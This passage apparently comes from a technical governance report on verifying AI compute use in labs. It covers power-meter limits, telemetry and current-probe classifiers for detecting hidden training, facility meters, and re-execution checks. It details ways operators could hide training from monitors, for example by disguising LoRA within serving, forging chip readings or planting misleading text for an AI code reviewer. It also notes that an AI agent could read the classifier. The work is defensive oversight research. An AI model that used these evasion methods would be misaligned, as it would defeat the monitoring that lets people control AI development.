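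Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100. They used matrix multiplications because the size of the matrices gives the exact number of operations. Across 60 combinations of number format, kind of data and storage location, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers chosen to make as many bits as possible flip at every step.

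The number format accounted for most of the spread, with a factor of 13.5. Changing the values in the matrices made a 1.88-fold difference, because a circuit switches little when it receives the same bits again. Storing the data farther from the arithmetic units added only 4%, but matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches, so a job that used memory more heavily would probably show a bigger difference. The cluster's settings did not let the researchers control the clock, so they estimated from other work that voltage changes could add a factor of about 1.5.

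### Why one power reading fits many workloads

Suppose the authority knows that a chip is using 16-bit numbers and drawing 220 watts above its overhead. In the A100 tests, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data, so the chip could be running anywhere from about 100 trillion to 200 trillion operations per second. The power reading would be the same at either rate, and watching for longer wouldn't help, because the operator can sustain either one indefinitely.

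An operator can exploit this by declaring 100 trillion operations per second, using little energy to do them, and using the remaining electricity for something else. Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest number of hidden operations that the power reading can't rule out, divided by the number the machine could do in the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means the operator could hide computation equal to a tenth of the machine's peak capacity.

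### The two limits on hidden work

The first limit is energy. The authority knows how many operations the operator declared, but not what each one cost. To avoid accusing an honest lab, it has to accept any total up to the declared operations at their highest plausible cost, plus the highest plausible overhead. A dishonest operator can do three things to stay below that total:

- choose data that makes the declared work as cheap as possible
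- keep the overhead as low as possible
- choose the cheapest operations for the hidden work

The energy saved by the first two pays for the hidden operations. Let h be the share of the machine's peak capacity that the declared work uses. In units of that capacity, the energy limit is:

energy limit = [h × (highest − lowest declared cost) + overhead range ÷ peak speed] ÷ lowest hidden cost

The energy values are in joules per operation, and the overhead range is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead, in watts. This limit rises with h because an operator can hide more undeclared computation when there is more declared work.

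The other limit is machine time. Declared work that uses a share h of the capacity occupies at least that share of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the chip does hidden operations γ times faster than declared ones, because they use a simpler number format, then:

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

β is whichever limit is smaller. Energy limits the hidden work when the machine is lightly loaded, and time does when it is busy. A machine whose declared work really used its full peak capacity would have no room for hidden work.

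Kimpson and colleagues illustrate the time limit with an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the available time. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. In the free half, the operator could run as many 8-bit operations as the chip could run 16-bit operations in the whole period, so β is 1. Based on the A100's measured energy use, the energy limit at that point is about 1.3, so a power meter wouldn't prevent this extra work.

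A lab can be in that position without arranging its work unusually, since training commonly runs at about half of peak speed. But the spare time comes in short gaps, which a second job might not be able to use. The time limit doesn't account for that difficulty, which resolves the uncertainty in the operator's favor.

### What the A100 measurements gave

To calculate β, the researchers also needed the overhead and the energy used by a hidden operation. An idle A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for 5% error in the chip's power sensor widened the overhead range to 41.2 watts.

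One study estimated the energy used per hidden operation by running a fixed amount of declared work in each ten-second window, adding different amounts of hidden work, and measuring how much the energy rose. This gave the energy used by an extra operation on a chip that was already switched on. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overestimated this figure by including a share of the overhead. After allowing for statistical error, the study used 0.51 picojoules per 8-bit operation and 0.76 per 16-bit operation.

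With these figures, β was 1.16 in the worst case, which occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity. In one second of an A100's time, the sums are as follows:

1. The declared work is 131 trillion operations, which could cost anything from 144 to 287 joules.
2. An operator that does them at the lowest cost saves 143 joules, and another 41 joules by keeping the overhead down.
3. At 0.51 picojoules each, those 184 joules pay for about 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times what the chip could do in a second with 16-bit numbers.
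4. The declared work leaves 0.58 seconds free, which is just enough time to do them.

The hidden work would be almost three times as large as the declared work.

This calculation sets every quantity to the value that most favors the operator, and a real job may not be able to reach all of those values at once. The researchers therefore also built and ran a cheating schedule. The honest run did some 16-bit work on data that takes a lot of energy to process, then sat idle until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run did the same number of operations on data that takes less energy and used the savings for hidden 8-bit work. It passed the test if its energy use stayed within the honest run's normal variation. The largest hidden load that passed used 41% of the machine's capacity, alongside declared work that used about 22%. The formula gives a limit of 72% at that level of declared work, so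 the attack reached a little over half of that limit.

The 0.41 is a count of operations, and it doesn't show that anyone could hide that much training. The hidden operations use about 0.54 picojoules each, which is what the researchers measured for multiplying 8-bit zeros, and training a model on zeros would be pointless. When they measured part of a real language model processing real text, the more efficient of its two configurations used about 2.5 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy needed for 0.41 would be enough for less than 0.1.

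The 1.16 figure may be too high or too low. It falls to 0.91 if calculated from the speeds the researchers' own programs reached instead of the published peak speeds. But the researchers couldn't vary the chip's clock speed, and an operator who could would have a wider range of energy use per operation to exploit. They also tested only one model of chip.

### Which restrictions bring β down to 0.059

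Verifiers usually have more than a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues add restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Restriction | Change to the calculation | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | Declared cost lies between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| The inspector repeats the declared work at the same clock speed and measures its cost | Declared cost is known to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
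| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language model in the tests | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip stays in use for the whole period | Overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

A safety authority can meet the first condition by reading the job's code and settings, provided that it has the version that ran.

Repeating declared work (re-execution) is also easier inside a lab, because the authority can use the real code and data on chips of the same model. Three other A100s gave energy figures within 2–3% of the first one's. But the second row applies only if the authority also knows the original job's clock speed. If it doesn't, the operator could have run the job at a lower voltage than the authority did, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would stay at about 1.

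They suggest three ways to establish the clock speed: the chip could report it in a form nobody can forge, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. They consider none of these ready to use. An authority inside a lab could get management to order a fixed clock speed, which would be enough to deal with a team running a side project. But the administrators who set the lock could also lift it, and the readings that would show the change come from chips they control. If the operator itself is hiding a run, the authority would still need something like the antenna.

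The third row contributes the most after re-execution, but it is a guess about what the operator is hiding, and nobody can impose it. The guess is reasonable in that people hide a run to get a useful model, and useful work takes more energy than multiplying zeros. Even without re-execution, putting 2.53 picojoules into the formula reduces β from 1.16 to about 0.40. But the 2.53 figure comes from one layer of one model, Pythia-6.9B, converted to 8-bit integers and processing text rather than being trained. A hidden training job could use more or less energy per operation, and the researchers say their measurement is not a minimum for all useful computation.

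As an alternative to the third row, they also consider assuming that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, because they argue that training a leading model from scratch with 8-bit integers isn't practical. This assumption reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66 with the meter and the format check alone, and to 0.23 with re-execution. It is weaker on newer chips such as the H100, where a hidden run could regain the speed advantage by using 8-bit floating-point numbers, which suit training better than integers.

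The last restriction only requires that the chip was never cold, which is true of any chip that spends the whole period on declared and hidden work. The overhead then accounts for about 70% of what remains. If the authority could measure the overhead directly instead of estimating its range, β would fall to 0.030.

Even a share of 0.059 is a lot of computation on a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for multiple chips, and they warn that an operator could choose how to spread the declared work among them. If the same share applied across 10,000 A100s, it would equal 425,000 chip-hours at peak speed in a 30-day month, more than four times the limit of 100,000 chip-hours suggested earlier for a significant run. A power meter that satisfied every row of the table still couldn't rule out a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

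### What the two assumptions hide

All of these figures assume a perfect meter. Kimpson and colleagues ignore random noise because it averages out over a long period, but a calibration error doesn't. A meter that always reads 3% low misses 3% of the power. The researchers took their readings from the sensor inside the chip, which a suspicious authority wouldn't trust. A meter on the power cable would also measure power-supply losses and fan power, which would widen the overhead range and raise β.

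Estimating computation from power draw also assumes that the meters cover every circuit feeding the servers. Servers often have two power supplies on separate circuits, so a meter on one circuit, however accurate, would miss the power delivered by the other. The authority needs to trace the cables before relying on the readings.

The researchers also assume that the declared work really ran. In the one-second example, suppose the operator declared 131 trillion operations and did none of them. The authority would still allow up to 287 joules for that work and 41 joules for variation in the overhead. That is enough energy for about 640 trillion hidden 8-bit operations, more than the chip can do in a second. The operator could use the whole machine for something undeclared, and the power reading would look normal. A power meter therefore adds little until the authority has confirmed that the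 declared jobs ran.

Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy over each period. Moment-to-moment changes in power contain more information, including the regular rhythm of training steps, which is more useful for identifying the kind of work that ran than for estimating how much ran.

### What a building's electricity total can still show

Crude power totals are much better at showing whether machines are on than how much computation they ran. Scher and Thiergart describe one such check, "power accounting", in which an inspector uses the number and type of a data centre's declared chips to work out how much power it should draw, then compares that with its actual draw. A large excess suggests undeclared chips.

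*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, one with 1,000 about 1 megawatt, and one with 100 about 100 kilowatts. It notes that a steady 10-megawatt load doesn't identify an AI data centre, since cryptocurrency mines and factories look similar on the grid. A safety authority already knows what its building is for, so it only has to check whether the load matches the inventory.

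If a lab's building has a meter on its main supply and one on each listed hall, the authority can add up the hall readings, allow for cooling and lighting, and compare the total with the main meter. This check would catch an unlisted hall with 1,000 H100s running at full load, which would leave a gap of about 1 megawatt. In a month, that hall could supply 720,000 chip-hours, seven times the suggested limit for a significant run. The check could miss a hall with 100 chips, because the gap would be about 100 kilowatts, or 1% of a 10-megawatt building's load, and a warm week could change the cooling load by more than that.

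The expected draw is itself an estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculated the peak power of AI clusters from the type and number of their chips, doubling the chips' own power to cover everything else. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the figures owners reported, but because large clusters draw far more power than small ones, the estimate for any one site could still be well off. Average draw is also usually only a fraction of the peak. An authority inside a lab can get a better reference by running a known job in each hall and recording the meter reading.

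A meter is most useful when the lab says that machines are switched off or idle. If a lab said its cluster of 10,000 H100s was paused, a reading near 10 megawatts would contradict the claim. An idle chip still draws power, as the A100 tests showed, but far less than a working one. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme relies on a similar check. When inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, the owner switches them off and inspectors continuously confirm that they stay off.

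This would have worked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies had left the freed chips idle. To make a pause verifiable, a lab could name a cluster, stop all work on it, and let the authority read the meter. Outsiders could also look for heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks data centres, mentions thermal images taken by drones as one way to tell when a site is operating.

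The same comparison tests the idle hours in the chip-hour balance. If the operator says 500 chips were under repair for a month, their racks should have drawn little power. The authority can check that without knowing the number formats or how much energy each operation uses.

Batteries make it harder to infer computation from power draw over short periods. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect a practical meter to sit at the rack or at the supply to the building, with the operator in control of everything behind it, including energy storage that could smooth the load. A battery can power a hidden job for an hour, but it has to recharge, so the energy still appears in the monthly total. Energy from a generator behind the meter would not. The authority would have to look for generators or put its meters close to the racks, where they would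 record power from any source.

Metering closer to the chips also makes smaller jobs detectable. Baker and colleagues estimate that a treaty inspector who wanted small error margins might need a sensor for every chip, which could mean millions of devices, but that one per rack would be enough if larger errors were acceptable. A single lab with 10,000 chips in servers of eight would need 1,250 meters to cover every server. The authority could then check the power draw of each server the scheduler lists as idle, and so notice a job on eight servers that would be lost in a 10-megawatt total.

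## Telling training from other work by telemetry and power

A chip's total energy use sets only a loose limit on how much it computed, but moment-to-moment changes in its power give clues to the kind of work it was doing. Workload classification uses these changes, along with other measurements, to infer whether a chip is training a model, serving one or doing something else. In 2026 researchers published three tests of it, based on readings from inside the chip, a probe on the chip's power cable, and a simulated meter on a building's electricity supply. All three assumed a rule that allows little or no training. In a lab that trains models all day, the authority can use the results only in some places and at some times.

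### The physical marks of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips work through their shares of the data at the same time, then wait while the network averages their gradients. They draw more power while computing than while waiting, so the whole cluster's power swings up and down about once a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled these swings because they can disturb the electricity grid. In their model, chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% for the rest. But according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. Chips also pause together, at less regular intervals, to save checkpoints.

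Serving has no such steady rhythm. The software that answers users adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Serving may also run on smaller groups of synchronised servers, which makes the swings smaller (*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, 2026).

Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only reading it, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that nobody can completely disguise the extra energy this uses. Someone hiding a run can spread the energy out or train less, but can't do the same amount of training with only the energy that serving would use. An authority can use this argument only if it knows how much text the chips processed, because a chip that served three times as much text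 would use about as much energy as one that trained. The energy used per operation also varies.

The last mark of training is the weight update at the end of each step. The chip reads and rewrites many weights but does little arithmetic on each one, so memory limits its speed and the current it draws dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguishes training more than any other feature. LoRA updates far fewer weights, so its dip is shorter and easier to miss.

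A sensor's location determines which of these signs it can detect. A chip that trains alone never waits for other chips, so the once-a-second swing in power almost disappears. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, power varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of training. A meter on a building's supply measures the combined power of thousands of chips that swing together, but it's too slow and too far away to pick out a single chip's weight update.

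### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves:

- how busy the processor and the memory are
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data moving in and out of the chip

Their software collected these readings once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip. The readings contain no weights, training data or code, which protects the company's secrets from a government inspector. An authority inside a lab may care less about secrecy, but it can use the readings without asking each team for access.

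They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (including 421 that they had disguised), 352 were runs of finished models, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and described each window with 166 figures, such as the average power or how regularly the readings repeated. They then classified each window with a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the figures, and lets the trees vote.

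The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training, which would cause many false alarms a day on a large cluster. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

The classifier needs to look at patterns over time because simpler measures fail. Rahman and Tajdari tried sorting workloads by the amount of arithmetic done per byte fetched from memory. Of 286 non-training settings, 101 fell inside the range typical of training. Processing a user's prompt was especially hard to distinguish from training because it uses the chip in nearly the same way as a training run's forward pass.

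The classifier's accuracy also depends on which chips supply the examples. When the researchers built it from eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time on undisguised work. A classifier built only on a consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A lab can avoid this problem by recording examples on every type of chip it owns.

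Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds, improving it after each one. They tested 20 families of disguise, including changing how hard the chip worked, using less memory, imitating other programs, mixing training with serving, and spreading the work over several chips. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed one of these families completely. After the researchers added examples of a disguise to its training data, it detected that disguise every time. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it without one family at a time and then tested it on that family. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips, but on a single chip its detection rate fell below 90% for five of the 20 families.

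The classifier did worst when the person hiding the run knew how it worked. Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of the previous round's classifier and let them design disguises to beat it. The improved classifier, which had not seen these disguises, caught 87% of disguised full fine-tuning on average and only 43% of disguised LoRA. The researchers compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Such access would be much more plausible inside a lab, where the authority may run the classifier on the lab's own servers and may have asked the lab's engineers to help build it. An AI agent working under an engineer's permissions might also be able to read it.

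All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software can replace them with false figures or replay readings from an approved job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system needs three protections:

1. The monitoring program must get the readings from a part of the chip that the operator can't alter.
2. The chip must sign the readings, so that nobody can swap them on the way or send old ones again.
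3. The chip must verify the monitoring program when it starts, so that nobody can replace it with one that calls everything serving.

Nobody has yet built all of this into the chips that labs use. How much the authority needs it depends on who is hiding the run. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips and controls only their own programs from the owner of the hardware, who controls everything. A researcher with a side project is like the customer and normally can't change what the chip reports. An administrator is like the owner, so the authority can't rely on these readings if it suspects the people who run the cluster.

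A separate power meter can check some of the chip's own readings. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power reading with that of a cheap smart plug at the wall. For undisguised work, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt. But some disguises made the CPU work so hard that the rest of the machine drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80, and only the plug measured this extra power. A meter on each server could therefore expose some disguises that look convincing in the chip's readings.

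The tests never used more than eight chips at once, so they don't show how the classifier would do on a run across many servers. They also covered only Nvidia chips released since 2020, and few of the workloads resembled a real service that answers many users at the same time. That last gap matters most to a lab, because it would most want to use the classifier on its serving clusters.

### A probe on the power cable

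Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the forgery problem by measuring with a device that the operator doesn't control. They clamped a current probe, which senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Software on the chip can't alter what the probe records, so the only way to produce misleading readings is to change the work the chip does.

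The dataset contains 930 recordings of undisguised work. Seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, were each run in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up gradients from several batches before each weight update. The other recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. One random forest decided whether a recording showed AI work, and a second decided whether that work was training. The classifier used 30 features that describe the shape and rhythm of the current, regardless of its overall level.

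On models it had not seen before, the classifier was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The probe doesn't have to be so fast, since accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. Nearly all the useful information is in slower changes.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The table gives the share that the classifier recognised as training. For the middle column, the classifier was trained only on undisguised work. For the last column, it was also trained on the other three disguises, but not on the one being tested.

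| Kind of disguise | Trained on undisguised work only | Trained on the other disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% |
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with serving | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with serving | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Mixing LoRA with serving, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA mixed with serving was hard to detect because the weight update took up only about 1% of the recording. The classifier described each five-second recording as a whole, so such a short event hardly changed the result. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for a single brief, deep dip in the current and checks that the dip has the slow fluctuations typical of a weight update. If it does, the rule changes the label from serving to training.

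The researchers set the rule's threshold just high enough that it mislabelled none of their recordings of serving or non-AI work, which guaranteed no extra false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule caused a few extra false alarms. The rule also looks for one particular mark of training, and they designed it after seeing the disguise it had to catch.

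The disguises cut training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The two-day fine-tune from the earlier examples took 3,072 chip-hours, so a disguised version would need between about 4,300 and 10,000 chip-hours for the same amount of training. That is still far too little to show up in the chip-hour balance of a large cluster. The slowdown may also be a weak deterrent on a serving cluster, where some of the serving work mixed in with the training could be work the lab needed anyway.

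Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and their serving recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Two of their classifiers behaved differently when Kimpson, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), ran them on his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguised workloads labelled every recording of prompt-reading as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of those recordings, but it completely missed one training run that shared the chip with a serving job. Kimpson's measuring equipment and workloads were different, which may explain some of this. Before relying on someone else's classifier, an authority should test it on the lab's own serving work and on training runs that the authority has hidden there.

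An authority inside a lab can fit probes more easily than a foreign inspector can, because it can enter the building at any time. But none of these tests used one probe for several chips, so covering a 10,000-chip cluster the same way would take 10,000 probes.

### A meter on the building's supply

A single meter on a building or hall would be far cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues, whose A100 tests measured how much computation can go unnoticed in a power reading, also studied what such a meter could detect. In their scenario, a data centre's operator declares that it is mainly serving a model but secretly uses the same capacity for a large training run. The meter can pick up the run's once-a-second rhythm, provided the analysis can follow the rhythm as it drifts. It drifts because every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow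 the whole run for anything from seconds to hours.

Their detector borrows a technique that sonar operators use to follow the hum of a moving vessel. It works through a five-minute recording in four stages:

1. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
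3. It compares each frequency with the typical strength in that frame. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a frequency 20 times stronger than usual has a contrast of about 3.
4. It looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.

The score rewards strong rhythms and penalises jumps:

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

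Each step is 0.0625 cycles a second. Suppose a rhythm with a contrast of 3 drifts upwards by one step between each of three frames. Its path scores (9 − 2) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. If the strongest swings in three frames are instead random, with contrasts of 2 at 0.5, 1.5 and 0.75 cycles a second, joining them would take 28 steps and score −7.3. The detector would select a steadier path with weaker contrasts, which would also score low. A drifting rhythm keeps a high score because its peaks form a smooth path, which random fluctuations lack.

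Kimpson and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large hidden run would trigger an alarm. The detector caught at least 96% of the runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A longer averaging time also lowers detection, because averaging over a full second blends the high and low parts of the cycle. An ordinary meter that reports hourly totals would not work, however accurate it was.

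The researchers also simulated eight kinds of disguise. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked well, and its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. A large run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they also asked how many runs the detector would catch over a whole day.

To do this, they combined the evidence from successive recordings. For each one they worked out p, the share of simulated recordings without a large hidden run that scored at least as high. They turned this into a number:

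evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

An unremarkable recording with p = 0.5 gives 0.71, and a very unusual one with p = 0.001 gives 15.8. The detector multiplies these numbers together as they come in and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000, so three very unusual recordings in a row would be enough. If there is no hidden run, the unremarkable recordings keep lowering the product, and the chance of a false alarm stays below about one in 1,000 however long the authority watches. This test caught 44% of the runs under the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught all the rest, because in some runs the evidence didn't grow at all.

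The chips run just as fast with this disguise, but the model learns less from the same computation. When the researchers trained a small language model with two forms of the disguise, it needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result. Tuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the lower figure only to 81%. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the run of 10^25 FLOP that needed 6.9 million chip-hours would need about 13.3 million with 93% more computation. A run that large would show up in the chip-hour balance even with a shared error of 5% in the authority's estimates. Avoiding the meter therefore makes a run harder to hide in the accounts. However, the small model had only 30 million weights, and nobody knows whether a leading model would need the same proportion of extra computation.

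All the power data in this study were simulated. The researchers generated the training power from Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements. They built the serving simulation themselves and could not check it against real recordings, because companies keep those private. The 96% and 1% figures therefore describe how the detector would perform in a data centre that behaves like the simulation. A lab could resolve much of this uncertainty by installing a fast power meter and recording its own workloads.

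The detector also responds to any steady rhythm, even one that doesn't come from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a power controller that switches on and off, and serving requests that arrive in regular waves. Several detection methods labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. The researchers add that bulk evaluations, which labs run constantly, may have a similar rhythm.

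Some buildings may smooth out the rhythm without meaning to hide training, because grid operators dislike sudden swings in power draw. *EasyRider* proposes equipment at the racks to do this. The authority could again move its meter closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the energy store that does the smoothing, because it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

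### What changes in a lab that trains all day

The treaty proposals that motivate these studies forbid large training runs or limit them to a few approved sites, so detecting that a chip is training gives an inspector important information. In a lab with a dozen declared runs in progress, however, a perfect classifier would correctly flag thousands of chips as training without showing which of them, if any, were working on an undeclared model.

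In the facility study, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that an ordinary data centre, with no large hidden run, already contains four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together take up 10% of the computing equipment's peak power. They set the alarm level so that these jobs would seldom trigger it. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, each job would use about 125 chips on average. In a 30-day month, 125 chips supply 90,000 chip-hours, just short of the 100,000 suggested earlier for a significant run. With the alarm set this way, a hidden run of almost that size would pass as normal background.

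Recalibrating the detector for a busy lab wouldn't solve the problem. The detector returns only the best path, which in a training lab would usually belong to the largest declared run, so it would miss the weaker path of a smaller hidden run with its own rhythm. The researchers say that their method would also find the rhythms of permitted training, and that they would need the total energy to work out which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is. But total energy was a weak guide in their A100 tests.

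The authority could try to match each rhythm to a declared run. A declared run's training log shows how long its steps take, so the authority could roughly estimate its rhythm and ask about any rhythm that no declared run accounts for. None of these studies tested that idea. It would also be difficult at a site that runs many copies of the same job, because a hidden copy could have the same rhythm as the declared ones. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes campuses that are filling up with large fleets of nearly identical fine-tunes.

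Monitoring single chips rather than the whole building lets the authority compare each chip's activity with its entry in the scheduler's log. A classifier adds almost nothing when it confirms a "training" entry, but it is useful when it detects training on a chip logged as "evaluation", "serving" or "under repair". It could catch jobs like the fine-tune that an engineer filed as "eval-tone". A reliable classifier would also improve the chip-hour balance by settling whether a server's ambiguous readings came from training or serving.

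Classification is least reliable on short fine-tunes of sensitive models, which are the runs a lab has most reason to worry about. LoRA needs the least compute for such a fine-tune, and LoRA mixed with serving was the hardest disguise to detect with either the telemetry or the probe. The classifier can check a two-day run thousands of times, but the results aren't independent. A disguise that works in one minute will probably work in the next, which is also why some runs in the facility study went undetected for a whole day.

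### Serving clusters and pauses

A lab can recreate the conditions of the research by reserving some of its clusters for serving and forbidding all training there. Any sign of training on those clusters is then a reason to investigate. Suppose the lab reserves 3,000 of its 10,000 chips, which supply 2.16 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours each month. An authority that trusts the classifier no longer has to account for those hours by estimating how efficiently the chips answered users. That estimate is hard to make because the number of requests and the speed of the chips change all day.

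The rule has to hold in practice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 chips that engineers can use for either training or serving. A lab that moves chips between the two would have to tell the authority about each change in advance, or the classifier would keep flagging legitimate training. If the lab also fitted the clusters covered by the rule with the slow network links described earlier, the classifier would mainly have to catch small runs.

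There is some evidence that this could work. Kimpson's signature check, which learns what declared serving looks like rather than what training looks like, detected all 188 bursts of training he hid in serving work on one chip. The classifiers would need examples of every kind of serving the lab does, including clusters that only read prompts, because prompt-reading was the work they most often misclassified as training.

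A serving cluster that shows no sign of training could still have contributed to a training run by generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning while the weight updates took place elsewhere. To rule this out, the authority would need to know where the cluster's output goes, which power and temperature readings can't show.

Classification could also help confirm a pause. The earlier check on a paused cluster, reading its power meter, works only if the chips are off or idle. With a classifier, the lab could stop training on a named cluster and keep using the chips to serve customers, and the pause could still be checked. OpenAI's partial pause in August would have been harder to check this way, because some training was still allowed and a classifier watching all of the company's chips would have detected it throughout the two weeks.

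Smaller research kept running during Anthropic's delay to its next model, so the delay is closer to what the facility study simulated, a data centre with a few small training jobs and no dominant run. A fast meter on the cluster meant for the new model could show whether a large run had started there. The authority would have to record the cluster's normal background before the delay began and make sure no other large declared run shared the meter. It would also need someone to confirm which cluster the new model would use, because a run on a different cluster wouldn't appear on the meter.

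## Checking that a job is what its label says

Suppose the engineer who filed the two-day fine-tune as "eval-tone" mislabeled it on purpose. The scheduler lists the job, its 3,072 chip-hours are accounted for, and the power readings match the log, so none of these records reveals the false label. A classifier built from examples of training might flag the job, but such classifiers miss LoRA mixed with other work most often. To settle the question, the authority has to compare the label with the computation itself.

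### Reading the job

The simplest method is to open the job's files. Few labs would let a foreign inspector do this, but an authority inside the lab can do it every day. Training code changes the model's weights and evaluation code doesn't, so someone who knows the lab's software could usually tell the two apart in minutes.

A busy cluster runs far more jobs than a few people can review. Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could inspect code and data for anything out of place. An authority could use such a model to sort the jobs, then have people review those it marks as doubtful and a random sample of the rest. The authority should expect someone hiding a run to plant text in the code that misleads the model.

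Reading the training data also gives the best evidence of what the training was for. The two fine-tunes that no compute limit could distinguish, one for shorter answers and one for help with attacks, differed only in their training examples. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check such data. The authority can trace a sample of examples back to their source, compare word frequencies with what is normal for that kind of text, or measure how well an existing model predicts the examples. Those it predicts very badly may be disguised data, such as encoded biological sequences.

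As with the scripts that Slurm saves, the files the authority reads may not be the ones that ran. The lab can reduce this risk by having the scheduler start jobs only from a frozen copy of the code, whose fingerprint goes to the authority before the job begins. This is enough to catch careless mistakes and most side projects, but if the scheduler's administrators are helping to hide the run, they can start a job without the frozen copy. In that case the authority needs evidence that connects the files to what the chips did.

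### Running part of the job again

Re-execution provides some of that evidence. For a training job it works like this:

1. While the job runs, the software regularly saves a checkpoint. It also records the code version, the settings and the training examples that the chips used since the last checkpoint.
2. The software sends the authority a fingerprint of each checkpoint and its records as soon as it has saved them.
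3. When the job is over, the authority picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random. For each one it loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded examples, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

Baker and colleagues trace the method to two papers. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which a developer lets someone repeat parts of a model's training to support its claim to have trained the model. In 2023 Choi and colleagues developed "proof-of-training-data", which also checks whether the developer used the data it named, and tested defences against forged records. Baker and colleagues extend the method to serving, where the checker repeats a random sample of requests, and to work such as physics simulations.

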